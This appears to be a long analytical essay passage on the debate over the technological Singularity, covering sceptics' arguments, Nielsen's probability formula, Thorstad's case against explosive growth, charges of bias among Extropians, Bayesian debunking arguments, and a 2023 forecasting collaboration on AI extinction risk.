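McCarthy agreed with Kurzweil that human-level AI would come and would revolutionise society, but he objected to Kurzweil's date. He wrote that AI needed fundamental new ideas, which might take five years or five hundred, though he doubted it would take as long as five hundred.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, also accepted the possibility. In *The Singularity Is Far*, written after he read Kurzweil's 2005 book, he said that superintelligence and uploading were compatible with the known laws of physics and might even happen. But he was not convinced they would happen before 2045, or even before 2300. If forced "at gunpoint" to guess, he would say that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away.

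He gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject. Researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would probably have to answer first. The more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. Other clever people were already working on the Singularity, so he could do more good elsewhere. The Doomsday Argument also troubled him. It holds that we should be wary of assuming we live at the beginning of a long human history, because most people who ever live would then come after us. He had also learned little about the nature of intelligence from his own AI research, which included programming robots to play football.

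Some of these are reasons to doubt the Singularity, but the point about other people's work is only a reason to work on something else. A person could be certain that the Singularity will happen and still leave the work on it to specialists.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. A problem looks very hard to anyone who cannot solve it, whether the solution is five years off or a hundred. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight had still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away. This is a good reply to Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia, and Aaronson's own first reason supports it, since he had said that even the greatest mathematicians could not tell how far they were from solving the hardest problems. But the same reply undermines a confident forecast of 2045. Of the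 three estimates, McCarthy's five years or five hundred withstands it best. Aaronson still had reasons for his guess, whether or not it has aged well.

Aaronson had trouble with one part of the idea, that future minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Any computer above a certain threshold can simulate any other, though perhaps slowly. If minds work the same way, a human could in principle follow a superhuman mind in extreme slow motion. This gives Hanson's objection some mathematical support, but it may not help in practice, because a person who needs a million years to follow one day's events doesn't understand them in any useful sense.

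Nick Szabo, a computer scientist whom Hanson had invited to the symposium, doubted that the Singularity was a coherent idea. He accepted that computers help to design better computers, and that growth might speed up for a time. But the number of particles within reach limits how much information anyone can process. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would grow in volume only with the cube of time, so every exponential curve must eventually flatten. A commenter replied that computing power could double many more times before reaching these physical limits. Szabo's argument shows that growth will end, but not that it will end before machines are far more intelligent than people.

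His argument about specialisation is more worrying for believers. He wrote that machines had taken over human abilities one at a time, first arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Because a modern economy rewards extreme specialisation, he expected specialised machines to beat any general intelligence in the marketplace. He added that learning programs need an accurate simulation to practise in, which engineers can build for an electric circuit but not for most of the world. A commenter objected that the market also rewards generality; Google, for example, wanted to answer any question a user might ask. The dispute is about engineering and economics, and the general-purpose AI models of the 2020s are an obvious test of it.

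### Nielsen's formula

The physicist Michael Nielsen had taken part in the 1998 symposium. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to work out how far reasonable people could disagree. He divided the Singularity into three events:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than humans.
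- C: this transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable. C is the Singularity.

He assumed that B can happen only if A does, and C only if B does. The probability of the Singularity is then

p(C) = p(C|B) p(B|A) p(A),

where p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen argued for ranges instead of single values.

| | p(A) | p(B given A) | p(C given B) | Result, p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
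| Widest reasonable range | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.2% to 73% |
| Moderate range | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.2% to 51% |

The highest reasonable estimate is thus more than three hundred times the lowest. Someone can also think each step likely and still doubt the conclusion, because the probabilities multiply. A person who gives each of the three steps a 75% chance should give the Singularity only 42%. Two people can also reach the same estimate for opposite reasons. If both put p(C|B) at 0.5, they will both arrive at 4.5% when one is nearly sure of human-level AI but doubts self-improvement (0.9 × 0.1) and the other doubts human-level AI but thinks self-improvement would follow (0.1 × 0.9).

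Nielsen did not mean to excuse people who dismiss the subject. He thought much of their scorn was a superficial reaction to an idea that sounds like science fiction. He considered an estimate as low as one in five hundred hard to defend, and thought even those odds were close to a serious possibility. To justify a lower estimate, a person would have to know why AI or self-improvement could not happen, and nobody understood brains or intelligence well enough to know that. He pointed out that people are usually overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, participants who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

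Nielsen's lower limits are less secure than he supposed. Someone who thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next twenty centuries gives it a 5% chance of arriving in the first, half of Nielsen's minimum, without claiming any special insight. The minimum for the whole story also depends on how many steps it is split into. With six steps, each given a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, it would fall to one in a million. The formula also leaves out Vinge's routes through networks, brain-computer links and biology, and including them would raise the total.

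The formula is still useful for finding where people disagree. The sceptics discussed so far doubted different steps, and some doubted none.

| Sceptic | Main objection | Step in doubt | What the objection concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | AI needs new ideas that nobody can schedule | A | Timing |
| Aaronson | Human-level AI may take centuries or millennia | A | Timing |
| Szabo | Specialised machines will beat general ones | A | Possibility |
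| Hanson | Improvements get harder as minds get smarter | B | Possibility of runaway growth |
| More | Experiments, money and institutions slow everything down | B and C | Timing, mainly the speed of change |
| Benford | Friction will limit the change, and most people will be left out | C | Possibility of a total transformation |
| Nordmann | Past growth does not guarantee future growth | None directly | Believers' confidence |
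| Sawyer | Nothing makes progress our destiny | None directly | Believers' confidence |

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that an intelligence explosion will then make them orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans.

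This requires extraordinary growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold, so most advocates assume something faster. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. The growth also has to last. In 1960 von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the population was still finite when the paper appeared, a month before that date.

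Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, beginning with the burden of proof. He argues that an initially improbable claim needs strong evidence, and that showing explosive growth is physically possible isn't enough.

Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily caught fish go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The research needed to keep Moore's law going increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

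His third reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power supplies, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. His fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are already about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

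Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks few people would accept.

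Thorstad then asks whether the best-known arguments for an explosion overcome these doubts. Chalmers had argued that an increase in designers' intelligence produces at least a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems they build. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person could not have designed anything important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when easy ideas were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Bostrom's model assumes that machines get easier to improve as they become more capable. He based this on the belief that past progress had required roughly constant effort, but the effort needed to sustain Moore's law has risen steeply.

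Much of the dispute turns on how quickly ideas get harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a model from economics that makes this precise. In its usual form,

growth rate of A = c × I^λ × A^(−β),

where A is the level of the technology, I is the research effort, and c is a constant. The number λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If humans supply a fixed amount of effort, growth slows as A rises, just as Thorstad says. But if AI systems do the research, and their effort rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ−β). It then increases over time whenever λ/β is greater than one. Harder ideas alone do not prevent an explosion, because they may not get harder fast enough.

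In Thorstad's own example, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed to sustain that pace doubled only about four times, which puts λ/β at around five. If research effort had grown in proportion to transistor counts, progress would have accelerated sharply. Thorstad can reply that a machine with twice as many transistors isn't twice as good a researcher. If each doubling adds only a fixed amount of ability, research effort eventually falls behind the growing difficulty. His argument that ideas get harder to find therefore depends heavily on his argument that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

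The evidence is less clear for software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the returns to research may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the data are inconclusive. It recommends preparing for the possibility. Thorstad could accept this description of the evidence and still call the hypothesis undersupported. The disagreement would then be over how much to prepare for a possibility that nobody has confirmed or ruled out.

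Two papers clarify his point about bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that an explosion occurs only if the returns from greater efficiency and the returns from greater capability both exceed one, so rapid progress in efficiency cannot make up for slow progress in capability, or the reverse. A literal singularity requires infinitely many cycles of improvement, like doublings, to fit into a finite time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that the gains must also add up without limit. If every cycle takes at least a month, because somebody has to run an experiment or build a machine, there is no literal singularity, however large the gains. But gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on can still produce one if the cycles shorten quickly enough. Bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against a literal singularity than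 shrinking gains, though a process with monthly cycles could still transform the world.

Thorstad does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He called its growth assumptions "implausible" in a working paper (Thorstad, 2022) and "undersupported" in the published version, which has the same title. Calling them undersupported is mainly an objection to believers' confidence. But he also writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, a much stronger claim that his five reasons don't establish.

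He gives no probability of his own. In a survey cited by *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, AI researchers' median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. A researcher who gives that answer thinks such growth is unlikely on that timescale, but has considered the possibility.

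## The view that the believers are the biased ones, and what a charge of bias proves

Believers who blamed other people's disbelief on fear or lack of imagination could have their own belief explained in the same way. Superhuman machines might cure every disease, let people live indefinitely, and even revive those whose bodies a cryonics company had frozen. Many believers expected all this within their own lifetimes, and anyone who worked towards it could hope to play a part in the most important event in history. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that people believed in the Singularity because they wanted salvation, immortality and importance. Extropians were among the first to make this kind of complaint.

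### "Singularity-worship"

In late November 1996, members of the Extropians list discussed how to publicise the Singularity. Yudkowsky advised them to avoid the word "Extropian" where they could, because they were packaging an idea and "not the cult phenomenon". Anders Sandberg soon lost patience. *Singularity-worship* (Forste, 1996) quotes his complaint that many Extropians saw the Singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself". Sandberg called it a neat idea that fitted some trends, but thought it had no more support than the Marxist belief that the dictatorship of the proletariat is inevitable. If there was better evidence, he wanted to see a well-researched paper.

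Eric Watt Forste agreed, and wrote of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". (Some evangelical Christians believe that God will take the faithful up to heaven in the Rapture.) He pointed out that members could not agree on what the Singularity was, when it would happen, or even whether it would be good. He also asked how many of them were working on free software. James Rogers, who was writing a free database system, answered that the Singularity had become "an excuse not to do anything". He thought people should act as though it would never happen, if only to get things done.

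The best-known line from the thread is that the Singularity "has all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky later attributed it to Sandberg, adding "I believe", but he was probably wrong. Email programs put a mark in front of a line each time someone quotes it. In Yudkowsky's reply of 2 December 1996, Sandberg's known words have two marks and this line has one, so it seems to come from someone answering Sandberg. Yudkowsky addressed his reply to "my good Lyle and More", so the author was probably Max More, or possibly Lyle, another list member. Yudkowsky also quotes, with a single mark, the claim that there is no heaven and will be no Singularity, and that a wonderful posthuman future will take hard work.

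Yudkowsky, then seventeen, did not recognise himself in this description. He divided problems into those people had to solve before the Singularity, such as artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, and those they could leave until afterwards, such as how to revive frozen bodies. He thought people could use this division to decide what to work on. If they built greater-than-human minds as soon as possible, those minds would handle everything else, and he could not see how anyone got "from there to inactivity".

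Other parts of the message support his critics. He wrote that every argument against the Singularity came from a "merely human mind", which was a way to dismiss all objections in advance. His own arguments also came from a human mind, though he claimed a special insight into what greater intelligence is like. He also told the list that if he said they were wrong, they were "almost certainly wrong". When a member called him arrogant, Yudkowsky defended this remark with Sturgeon's law, the saying that 90% of everything is crap. By that law, any idea he rejected had a 90% chance of being wrong to begin with, but so did the Singularity. His better argument was that a single flaw can destroy a chain of reasoning, but that is true no matter who finds the flaw.

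In the same message he speculated that any sufficiently intelligent "Power" would search for the meaning of life, and that any Power able to threaten humanity would be bound by what it found. Hara Ra, another member, replied that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

### Work or waiting

The charge of passivity is about behaviour, so members could compare it with what people around them did. Peter McCluskey called the Singularity one of the most powerful motivators possible. He wrote that the more sudden the change, the easier it was to imagine one person determining whether friendly or hostile beings dominated the future. Sandberg accepted that McCluskey might be motivated, but guessed that 95% of people would become passive. He thought if individuals could change the entire future, most people would be terrified of making a mistake and would ask their politicians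 to make sure it never happened.

McCluskey did admit that the idea made him more complacent about some things, such as cryonics research. Eugene Leitl replied that the harm was already done. He argued that the Singularity might be delayed indefinitely, and that McCluskey might need a good method of freezing long before it came. Because very few scientists worked on the problem, Leitl said, even one more competent researcher would make a large difference. He added that he was not doing cryonics research and had not signed up to be frozen. Paul Wakfer called it "insane" for people who wanted to see this wonderful future to do virtually nothing to promote cryonics, though he later admitted exaggerating slightly.

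This exchange is some evidence against the theory that believers mainly want immortality. Anyone who wanted it badly and wasn't certain when the Singularity would come had good reason to support cryonics as insurance, yet Wakfer thought members were doing almost nothing for it. They may have wanted immortality less than their critics supposed, or been so sure of the Singularity that they saw no need for insurance.

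Yudkowsky (1997) conceded part of the point eight months later, in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*. He told the list about a professor who had read and liked his essay on the Singularity, and who said he might as well retire because everything he did would become obsolete. The professor was working on more efficient chickens. Yudkowsky asked whether feeding more people wouldn't help bring the Singularity about, and the professor decided not to retire after all. Yudkowsky was astonished, but accepted that the idea could lead to passivity and asked how to present it differently.

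Sandberg answered by distinguishing passive optimism, the belief that things will get better, from dynamic optimism, the belief that people can make them better. He suggested telling people that their choices would help decide which Singularity they got, such as one where a small elite leaves everyone else far behind or one where all minds merge. Nick Bostrom pointed out in the 1998 symposium that if the future after the Singularity is completely unpredictable, nobody can foresee how present actions will affect it, so nobody has a reason to try to shape it. A believer who wants to motivate people this way therefore has to give up the strong form of Vinge's prediction horizon.

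Sandberg returned to the subject in April 2001, in a thread called "Singurapture". He wanted more discussion of present and near-future problems that did not end with somebody saying that the Singularity would make them irrelevant, or that "People are too stupid to get it". The second remark ends a conversation because speakers who blame the listener's intelligence have no reason to look for a weakness in their own argument. Sandberg was criticizing a habit of his own side, since he believed in radical technological change as firmly as almost anyone on the list.

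A member called Zero Powers had written that for most people on the list, hope for the future was summed up in the word "Singularity". He thought a friendly superintelligence was the best hope of ending hunger, poverty, disease and religious hatred. Sandberg replied that people could already make progress on most of these problems. They could abolish customs duties, for instance, or use the internet to bring education to countries whose governments controlled information. He also doubted that a superintelligence would help much. If it declared the war on drugs a mistake, politicians might decide that the machine was wrong and pass laws against it. This assumes that a superintelligence would only give advice, and be no more persuasive than a human expert. Sandberg's general rule, that people should take radical possibilities into account but not rely on them, doesn't depend on that assumption.

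### A long history of similar hopes

David Brin, a novelist who took part in Hanson's symposium, placed the Singularity in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence. Most of these hopes were spiritual, and people pursued them through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the past century or so, others expected knowledge and technical skill to raise humanity to a higher state, a belief Brin called "techno-transcendentalism". Marxists and Freudians expected their theories to do this, and eugenicists expected it from selective breeding. Enthusiasts in the 1950s promised nuclear energy too cheap to meter, and later ones promised colonies in space. Brin noticed that such people often felt contempt for the society around them, which was often unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

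Brin then said that he too believed a singularity was highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept." He explained that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that people would have to become much saner and wiser or perish. That is a good reason to hope for the Singularity but not to expect it. Brin may have been half joking, but few believers gave such a clear example of wishful thinking, and he gave it just after describing the tradition it belonged to.

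Other critics made the comparison with religion. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said he was astonished that many of his friends and colleagues believed in an "eschatological cataclysm in our lifetimes", in which computers would become masters of matter and life. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes wrote that most Extropians had adopted a "millennial apocalyptic", and that this helped explain why they dismissed the dangers of new technology. Yudkowsky rejected the phrase as prejudicial. The religion scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson titled an essay *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*.

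The comparison is hard to test because it covers so many attitudes. Lanier's friends believed in what he called an "immanent doom", while Zero Powers hoped for an end to poverty and disease. If hope and dread both count as signs of religious belief, nearly anyone who expects a very large change will show one. A wish for salvation also does not easily explain dread of the Singularity, though people who expect a catastrophe may still enjoy being the few who saw it coming.

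Brin's list of earlier hopes is more useful, because it is ordinary evidence about how often such hopes come true. But it contains only disappointments. A fair count would include hopes that have partly come true, such as the eighteenth-century hopes that medicine would conquer disease and that machines would free people from toil. Even then, a poor record would only be a reason to start with a low estimate, which good evidence about machines could raise.

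### Carrico's critique

Dale Carrico, a persistent outside critic, called the whole outlook "Superlative" futurology. His post *achievement of superlative futurology* (2009) discusses the promises of superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance, which the transhumanist Michael Anissimov had called "seemingly inevitable" as long as civilisation survived and kept progressing. Carrico thought believers in superabundance hoped to escape politics, because tiny factories that could make anything would spare people from bargaining over a finite world. He also complained that loose talk about such factories had made it nearly impossible to sensibly discuss funding and regulating real nanoscale research.

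Carrico found the same way of speaking in a passage from 1929, in which a confident "soon" turned into a promise that the great change would ultimately come. The second claim is safer because no date can refute it. He thought the problem went beyond a few bad individuals, although he said the movement had an unusual number of gurus and followers. He was a cheerful atheist who considered much ordinary religious practice harmless. He objected instead to uncritical belief, groupthink, a craving for authority and disdain for the body.

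A commenter on Carrico's post *The Superlative Summary* (2007), signing as "Utilitarian", tried to answer his arguments one at a time. Utilitarian agreed that literal immortality was impossible, that some transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream scepticism, and that some AI researchers in the movement, including Ben Goertzel, had made badly calibrated claims for years. But Utilitarian rejected the argument from religious motives, because people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar motives and only antibiotics cure infections. Critics therefore have to examine the substance of a claim as well as the motives for believing it.

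Another commenter, jimf, replied that nobody inside the movement was examining the substance impartially because the movement was a cult, by which he meant a group whose leader nobody may challenge. Utilitarian could not identify such a leader among Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and the others, who often criticised one another. The Extropians' archive supports Utilitarian on this point, since Sandberg, More and Hanson all attacked popular versions of the idea in front of its supporters. A smaller group with one dominant thinker might fit jimf's description better.

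He also gave a more specific example, quoting from memory. He recalled that a member of SL4 had once reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI, and that nobody on the list seemed to find this outrageous. Jimf put the chance of an amateur destroying the world this way at "a fat zero", and Utilitarian agreed that it was close to zero. If the recollection is accurate, the episode is good evidence of inflated self-importance. It also suggests a way to detect bias, because a group that overestimates its own powers should make many short-term claims that fail.

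### Believers who fit the charge badly

A strong wish to escape human limits doesn't force anyone to believe that the escape will come soon. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More says that before he took an interest in accelerating technology, he had been struck by how limited people are in wisdom, emotional development and physical ability, and that he had always felt dissatisfied with these limits. His wish clearly came before his forecast. Yet in the 1998 symposium he had predicted only a slow "Surge". The titles of two essays he published in 2025 on his website, *Extropic Thoughts*, suggest that he had not changed his mind: "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity".

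Vinge believed the Singularity was likely, but he deliberately considered how he might be wrong. In February 2007 he gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome barring a catastrophe, but thought that a good planner should prepare for others. He suggested, as he had in 1998, that software might be the obstacle to a Singularity. He described futures in which the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returned, in which humanity enjoyed a long golden age of gradual progress, or in which civilisation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. He argued that self-sufficient settlements in space would give humanity its best hope of long-term survival.

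Someone who believed in the Singularity only for comfort would have little reason to spend an evening considering that it might not happen. Vinge was also frightened of it, so he is a poor example of wishful thinking. But he was one unusually careful man, and a critic could fairly answer that the typical enthusiast was more like Zero Powers.

### What a biased cause proves

Both sides were using what philosophers call a debunking argument, which challenges a belief by appealing to what caused it. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Guy Kahane (2011) gives the argument two premises. The first is that the belief has a particular cause. The second is that this cause does not track the truth, or roughly that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. If both premises hold, the person's belief is unjustified.

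An unjustified belief can still be true. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagined someone who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovers that somebody once slipped them a pill that causes this belief. They should stop trusting the belief until they have checked it, even though it is true. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Sigmund Freud called a belief an illusion when a wish is a large part of its motive, but added that illusions need not be false. His example was a girl of modest family who believes that a prince will marry her, since a few such marriages have happened.

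Probability makes the limits of a debunking argument clearer. Suppose an undecided person gives the Singularity a probability of 0.2 before hearing what anyone else thinks, and then learns that an acquaintance doesn't believe in it. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b),

where a is the chance that the acquaintance would disbelieve if the Singularity were coming, and b is the chance that they would disbelieve if it were not.

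Suppose the acquaintance dismisses anything that sounds like science fiction. They would be equally likely to disbelieve whether or not the Singularity is coming, so a and b are the same, perhaps 0.9. The result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72), or 0.2 again. Their disbelief is no evidence against the Singularity, but showing what causes it doesn't make the Singularity more likely.

An acquaintance who has studied the arguments can still be wrong, but is less likely to disbelieve in the Singularity if it is coming than if it is not, because some of the evidence will probably point that way. If the chance of disbelief is 0.5 when the Singularity is coming (a) and 0.8 when it is not (b), an undecided person's estimate should fall from 0.2 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.64), or about 0.135. If that person then learns that the acquaintance had never read anything on the subject, the estimate should return to 0.2.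 A believer who exposes a sceptic's bias can therefore undo the effect of the sceptic's opinion, but cannot raise the estimate any further by doing so.

A bias could produce evidence for the Singularity only if it caused more disbelief when the Singularity was coming than when it was not. Fear might do this if it grew as the machines improved. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.8, disbelief would raise the estimate slightly, to 0.22. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that fear grows this way, and can't assume it just because the sceptics seem afraid.

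The same calculation applies to believers. People who would embrace any promise of eternal life are equally likely to believe whether or not the Singularity is coming, so their belief leaves the estimate at 0.2. Showing that they believe because they want eternal life is no reason to lower it. Informed belief, however, is evidence. On the figures above, an informed person has a 0.5 chance of believing if the Singularity is coming and a 0.2 chance if it is not, so learning that such a person believes raises the estimate to about 0.385.

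Most groups probably contain both kinds of people. In the table, some people hold an opinion regardless of the facts, and the rest judge as the informed person does. The middle column covers the case where those with fixed opinions always disbelieve, and the last column covers the case where they always believe.

| Share who hold the opinion regardless | Estimate after hearing one disbeliever | Estimate after hearing one believer |
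|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 0.385 |
| Half | 0.172 | 0.238 |
| Nine in ten | 0.195 | 0.205 |
| All | 0.2 | 0.2 |

These illustrative numbers show that bias in a group weakens its opinion as evidence but doesn't turn it into evidence for the opposite view. Even when half the believers in a community would believe anything, hearing from one of them should raise the estimate a little. Applying the table to a real group requires knowing how large the biased share is, which neither the Extropians nor their critics found out.

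The number of people on each side is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ten informed people independently reach the same negative conclusion, the estimate falls from 0.2 to about 0.002. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, it falls only to 0.135. The public's disbelief was partly repetition, because most people had never studied the subject and took their opinion from someone else. So was much of the belief on the mailing lists, where members had read the same few essays. People also joined the Extropians list because they already liked such ideas, so it would have been full of believers whether or not a Singularity was coming.

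Debunking arguments are strongest against claims that other people have to take on trust. Yudkowsky's claim that he could build a superhuman AI within five years was one of these, so listeners had good reason to ask how much he wanted it to be true. But readers can check each step of Good's argument about machines that design better machines, and its strengths and weaknesses are the same whether Good hoped for immortality or dreaded it. Readers can also check Hanson's objection that improvements get harder to find, and believers don't answer it by calling him unimaginative.

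## Does difficulty imagining the future predict disbelief?

Some believers in the Singularity blamed disbelief on a lack of imagination. If they were right, people should think a future less likely when they find it hard to picture. Experiments on elections, illnesses and other ordinary events partly support this. But in 2023, a group of forecasters spent weeks studying the case that AI could destroy humanity this century and still thought it had almost no chance of doing so.

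### Pictures and probabilities

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the exercise made no difference to predictions of the team's record.

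Earlier studies had found that people think an event more likely after explaining how it could happen, apparently because they build a chain of causes leading to it. Carroll therefore asked some students to explain how the event could happen as well as picture it. Their predictions did not differ from those of students who only pictured it. A vivid story about superintelligence might likewise make people think superintelligence more likely without giving them any new reason to expect it.

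Many people try to picture the Singularity and fail. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of a 1985 study), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues varied how easily people could picture a disease's symptoms. People who imagined having easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. If the same thing happens with the Singularity, asking sceptics to try harder to picture it could make them doubt it more.

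Later experiments found similar effects. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, 22 participants imagined some future events many times and others a few times. They rated the events they had imagined many times as more detailed (3.70 against 3.03 on average) and more plausible (2.93 against 2.60). *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* is more relevant to the Singularity because it concerns something people consider unlikely. In two experiments, mock jurors read about a murder suspect who claimed a DNA match was a coincidence. They gave this claim more weight when the case made it easy to imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

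Imagining a new event can also make people more inclined to think that it happened in their own past, and some develop rich false memories of it, according to *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*. In other cases, imagination may improve judgement. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites a 2021 study which found that pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's sense of pandemic risks. The facts were essential to that exercise, because imagination alone can support a false belief as easily as a true one.

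This applies to believers as much as to sceptics. Members of SL4 read and wrote about superintelligence for years, and imagining it so often may have raised their estimates of its likelihood. Believers who cite these experiments to explain other people's doubt should also allow that their own confidence may be somewhat inflated.

The experiments also leave much of what believers claimed untested. Everyone in 1976 knew what an election victory looked like, but nobody has seen a world run by superhuman minds. And because the experimenters randomly assigned what people imagined, the results can show that imagining an event changes how likely people think it is, but not that people who doubt the Singularity are the worst at imagining it.

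Difficulty picturing the future may explain inaction better than it explains disbelief. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a theoretical paper, distinguishes how probable people think a future is from how easily they can use it in their thinking and planning. It argues that unprecedented futures are harder to imagine, and that people may understand a numerical projection but find it "difficult to inhabit". Someone could likewise sincerely give superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 and still choose a pension and a career as if the chance were zero.

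In surveys of more than 19,000 people, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found that people of all ages thought they had changed a good deal over the past decade but expected to change much less over the next. They called this the end-of-history illusion. But people may exaggerate how different they used to be, and expecting no change can be a sensible guess for someone who doesn't know which way they will change. If my liking for jazz is equally likely to rise or fall by two points, my best single prediction is that it will stay the same, even though I am certain it will change. The surveys also asked about personality, values and tastes, and a person can expect these to stay the same while expecting technology to change a great deal.

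### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* summarises a more direct test of whether unfamiliarity causes disbelief. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, AI experts and skilled general forecasters disagreed sharply about the risk of extinction, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the general forecasters had never properly understood the arguments, so the institute arranged an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

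*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project with eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

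The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read, made forecasts and argued online. The sceptics also had a reading list that included Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

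| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
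| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics hardly changed their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, a change the sceptics had not caused. Eight weeks of discussion therefore did very little to bring the two sides together.

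The sceptics were also willing to consider advanced AI. They gave slightly higher odds than the concerned group that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work this century. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. Several sceptics expected long delays while businesses adopted the technology, and some thought AI would need much better robots before it could threaten everyone. But their median date of 2450 leaves more than three centuries between AI that can do most mental work and AI that runs the world. The Forecasting Research Institute listed this gap as a topic for future research. Exponential growth bias could explain part of it, though the sceptics also had specific reasons for expecting delay.

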